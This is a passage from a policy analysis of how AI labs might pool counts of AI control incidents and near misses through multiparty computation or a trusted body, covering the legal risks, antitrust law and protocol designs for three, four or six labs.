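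In the theorems, a lab is "honest" if it follows the protocol, whatever count it enters. An honest majority is therefore possible even though all the labs would benefit if the public believed that incidents were rare.

A lab that wants a lower total can therefore leave incidents out of its log instead of attacking the protocol. To attack the protocol, its engineers would have to write altered software and keep quiet about it, and the signed messages might expose them. So an honest majority in the cryptographic sense seems a plausible assumption for a quarterly count, and much more plausible than assuming that the entries are truthful.

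Two other motives are more worrying. Labs may want to learn a rival's figures, and two of them could do so by secretly pooling their shares, without sending a false message. Labs may also prefer that no total be produced. If a majority of them refuses to take part, no protocol can produce an industry total, and only a law or pressure from customers could get them to join.

### Is a broadcast channel really missing?

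The six members of the Forum know each other and already have a secure system for sharing threat information. They could exchange public keys at a meeting and from then on broadcast over private links. The restriction to dominated functions would no longer apply as long as fewer than half of the members cheated.

A small group of named companies can fix the lack of a broadcast channel in an afternoon. It matters mainly to the system's designer, who must not replace the broadcasts with ordinary emails.

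### The case for a trusted body

Labs could also give their figures to an organisation they trust, which would make the cryptography unnecessary. For serious incidents, such an organisation can do much more than a joint computation can.

The federal practices ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. An investigating body can use this material to find out why a safeguard failed. It can apply one definition to every report and decide that 20 visa applications were one incident. If it has legal powers, it can require a lab to take part and demand missing records. It can also return to the reports later with new questions, which a joint computation does not allow.

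*AI Incident Reporting* describes how people who witness a near miss in aviation can report it confidentially to NASA, a neutral third party. Wong's proposal also draws on aviation.

### The case against it

A body that holds every lab's incident reports is an attractive target. Gekker and colleagues warn that a compromise of the sharing system could increase the risks it was meant to reduce.

Candid reports are also legally dangerous. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed and what the engineers knew at the time would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum says companies will limit voluntary sharing if it can trigger reporting obligations. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and openly.

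Multiparty computation avoids creating a central file of reports, but a court can still order a lab to hand over its own log. The hashes that would stop a lab from altering its log would also make the log better evidence against the lab.

The planned Standards Authority could also be captured by the companies it would oversee, since they are its founders. Stan notes that critics, including Bill Gates, have called self-regulation insufficient. A government agency would be more independent of the labs but less independent of politics. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Claims Journal.

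Rivalry between states is the hardest obstacle to a single trusted body, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to send its incident log to an American agency, or an American developer to a Chinese one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list the risks of such cooperation, including leaks of sensitive information and backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. They consider research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols more suitable for it than other areas.

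A joint computation could avoid sending the logs abroad, but its software would also be jointly developed infrastructure. Each side would have to write its own program from a public specification, or at least inspect every line of a shared program.

National authorities could also be the participants. The meeting where Wong spoke involved 22 countries and the European Commission. If each of the 23 entered the number of incidents reported to it, they could compute any function of those numbers over private links even if up to seven cheated, because seven is less than a third of 23. This is a derivation; Wong did not propose a particular method. The main difficulty would be double counting, since a developer may report the same incident to several authorities. The countries could assign each incident to the country where the developer is headquartered, but then some countries would have nothing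 to enter.

On balance, a trusted body is the better choice for serious incidents, where finding the cause matters more than keeping the number of incidents secret. Joint computation makes more sense for near misses and unreleased capabilities, which labs would otherwise keep to themselves.

### Competition law

Competition authorities worry when rivals exchange information, because it can help them coordinate. Cryptography does not remove this concern. Legality depends on what the companies learn and what they do with it, and they learn the same thing from a total whether it was computed under encryption or by a clerk.

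US companies currently have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists information and data sharing among the topics. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

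The agencies' earlier statements are mixed. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they once said that sharing technical information on cyber threats was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". Counts of containment failures are more like that kind of information than like prices.

However, aggregation is not a defence by itself. Agri Stats, which ran an information exchange for meat producers, recently settled a Justice Department case alleging that its data had helped producers raise prices and reduce output. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* cites the case as a reason for new guidance, and notes that the antitrust agencies have also withdrawn 1993 policy statements on health care.

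The safe harbour in those statements was a useful rule of thumb. It covered surveys of prices and wages if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of it. Three or four labs would have been too few. Six could have passed if their counts were fairly even, though replacing the third party with a protocol would have been new.

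Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging aggregated data is less likely to restrict competition if it is hard to recognise any one company's figures. An exact total for three labs fits this condition poorly, because each lab can work out the combined count of the other two.

The current American debate is mostly about a more drastic proposal, a broad antitrust exemption that AI companies have sought so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration has called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the FTC chair also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). OpenAI, however, said in September that the three companies did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety.

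A narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to what joint statistics would need. It would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Senators got a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but in mid-September any AI proposal had only a slim chance of becoming law that year.

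*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that a bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) takes the view that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the agencies. They were asked about slowing the release of new capabilities, which is legally riskier than counting incidents. Two suggested that the guidance could come through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Labs could request such a letter before first computing a joint statistic.

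The choice of statistic affects the legal risk. If the labs had agreed to slow down, a quarterly figure on unreleased models would let them check whether everyone was complying, which is what a cartel needs. A count of near misses would be much less useful for checking compliance. Labs that want an easy legal review should therefore compute safety figures before capability figures.

### A choice for three, four and six labs

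The choices below follow from the results above. In each case, the labs exchange keys at a meeting, run the protocol on their own computers and publish each statistic once a quarter.

| Labs | Example | Statistic | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Alarms for a catalogue of failures | Works even if two labs collude |
| 4 | The same and Meta | Total number of control incidents | Two linked labs still leave two others |
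| 6 | All members of the Forum | Total number of near misses, and failures seen by at least two labs | Larger group to hide in |

With keys and at most one cheater, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could guarantee their exact total. But Google has invested in Anthropic, and if the two pooled their figures, they could work out OpenAI's exact count from the total. As a majority, they could also stop the protocol from being fair.

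Alarms are safer than totals. The labs might agree on a catalogue of 20 failures and enter "yes" or "no" for each. With the alarm protocol of Gordon and Katz, every honest lab gets a result even if the other two cheat. Two colluding labs that both enter "no" can still find out whether the third has seen a failure, but not how often. As with any alarm, a lab that has seen a failure has little reason to report it. If the labs still want a total, they should first add a contributor with no ties to any of them.

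If at most one of four labs cheats, they are guaranteed to be able to compute any statistic, even without exchanging keys. But a standard protocol designed to withstand one cheater lets any two labs working together recover everyone's figures, so Google and Anthropic could read those of OpenAI and Meta.

The labs can prevent this by planning for three possible coalitions: Google with Anthropic, OpenAI alone, and Meta alone. Each lab splits its count into three random shares that add up to the count, one for each coalition, and gives each share to every lab outside that coalition. Each coalition then lacks one share of every other lab's count, so it cannot read that count. Since no two coalitions together include all four labs, the labs can compute the total with full security if they have a broadcast channel, which the keys provide.

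Google and Anthropic could still work out the sum of the other two counts from the result, but not either count on its own. The labs should use the federal definition of a control incident, agree to count a series of similar actions from one fault as one incident, and assign each incident to the quarter in which they detect it.

With six labs, a protocol that tolerates up to two cheaters would again be too weak if Anthropic, Amazon and Google colluded. The labs should instead use the three blocks described above, counting Microsoft in both of the first two, and split shares in the same way. They can then guarantee the total number of near misses even if one whole block cheats. If Anthropic, Amazon and Google pooled their figures, each of the other three companies would still have two others' counts to mask its own. By the formula of Baccarini and colleagues, the total would reveal about 0.29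 bits about each company's count, if all the counts were independent and followed the same normal distribution. If Microsoft also colluded, this would rise to 0.50 bits each for OpenAI and Meta.

For the catalogue of failures, six labs can ask whether at least two of them have seen each failure. This gives a single lab a better reason to answer truthfully than the plain alarm does, and one lab alone cannot cause a false alarm. If the key exchange did not take place, the labs could still guarantee the answer over private links with up to two cheaters, but the guarantee would no longer hold if Anthropic, Amazon and Google all colluded. The labs would have to wait for the meeting to compute the exact total.
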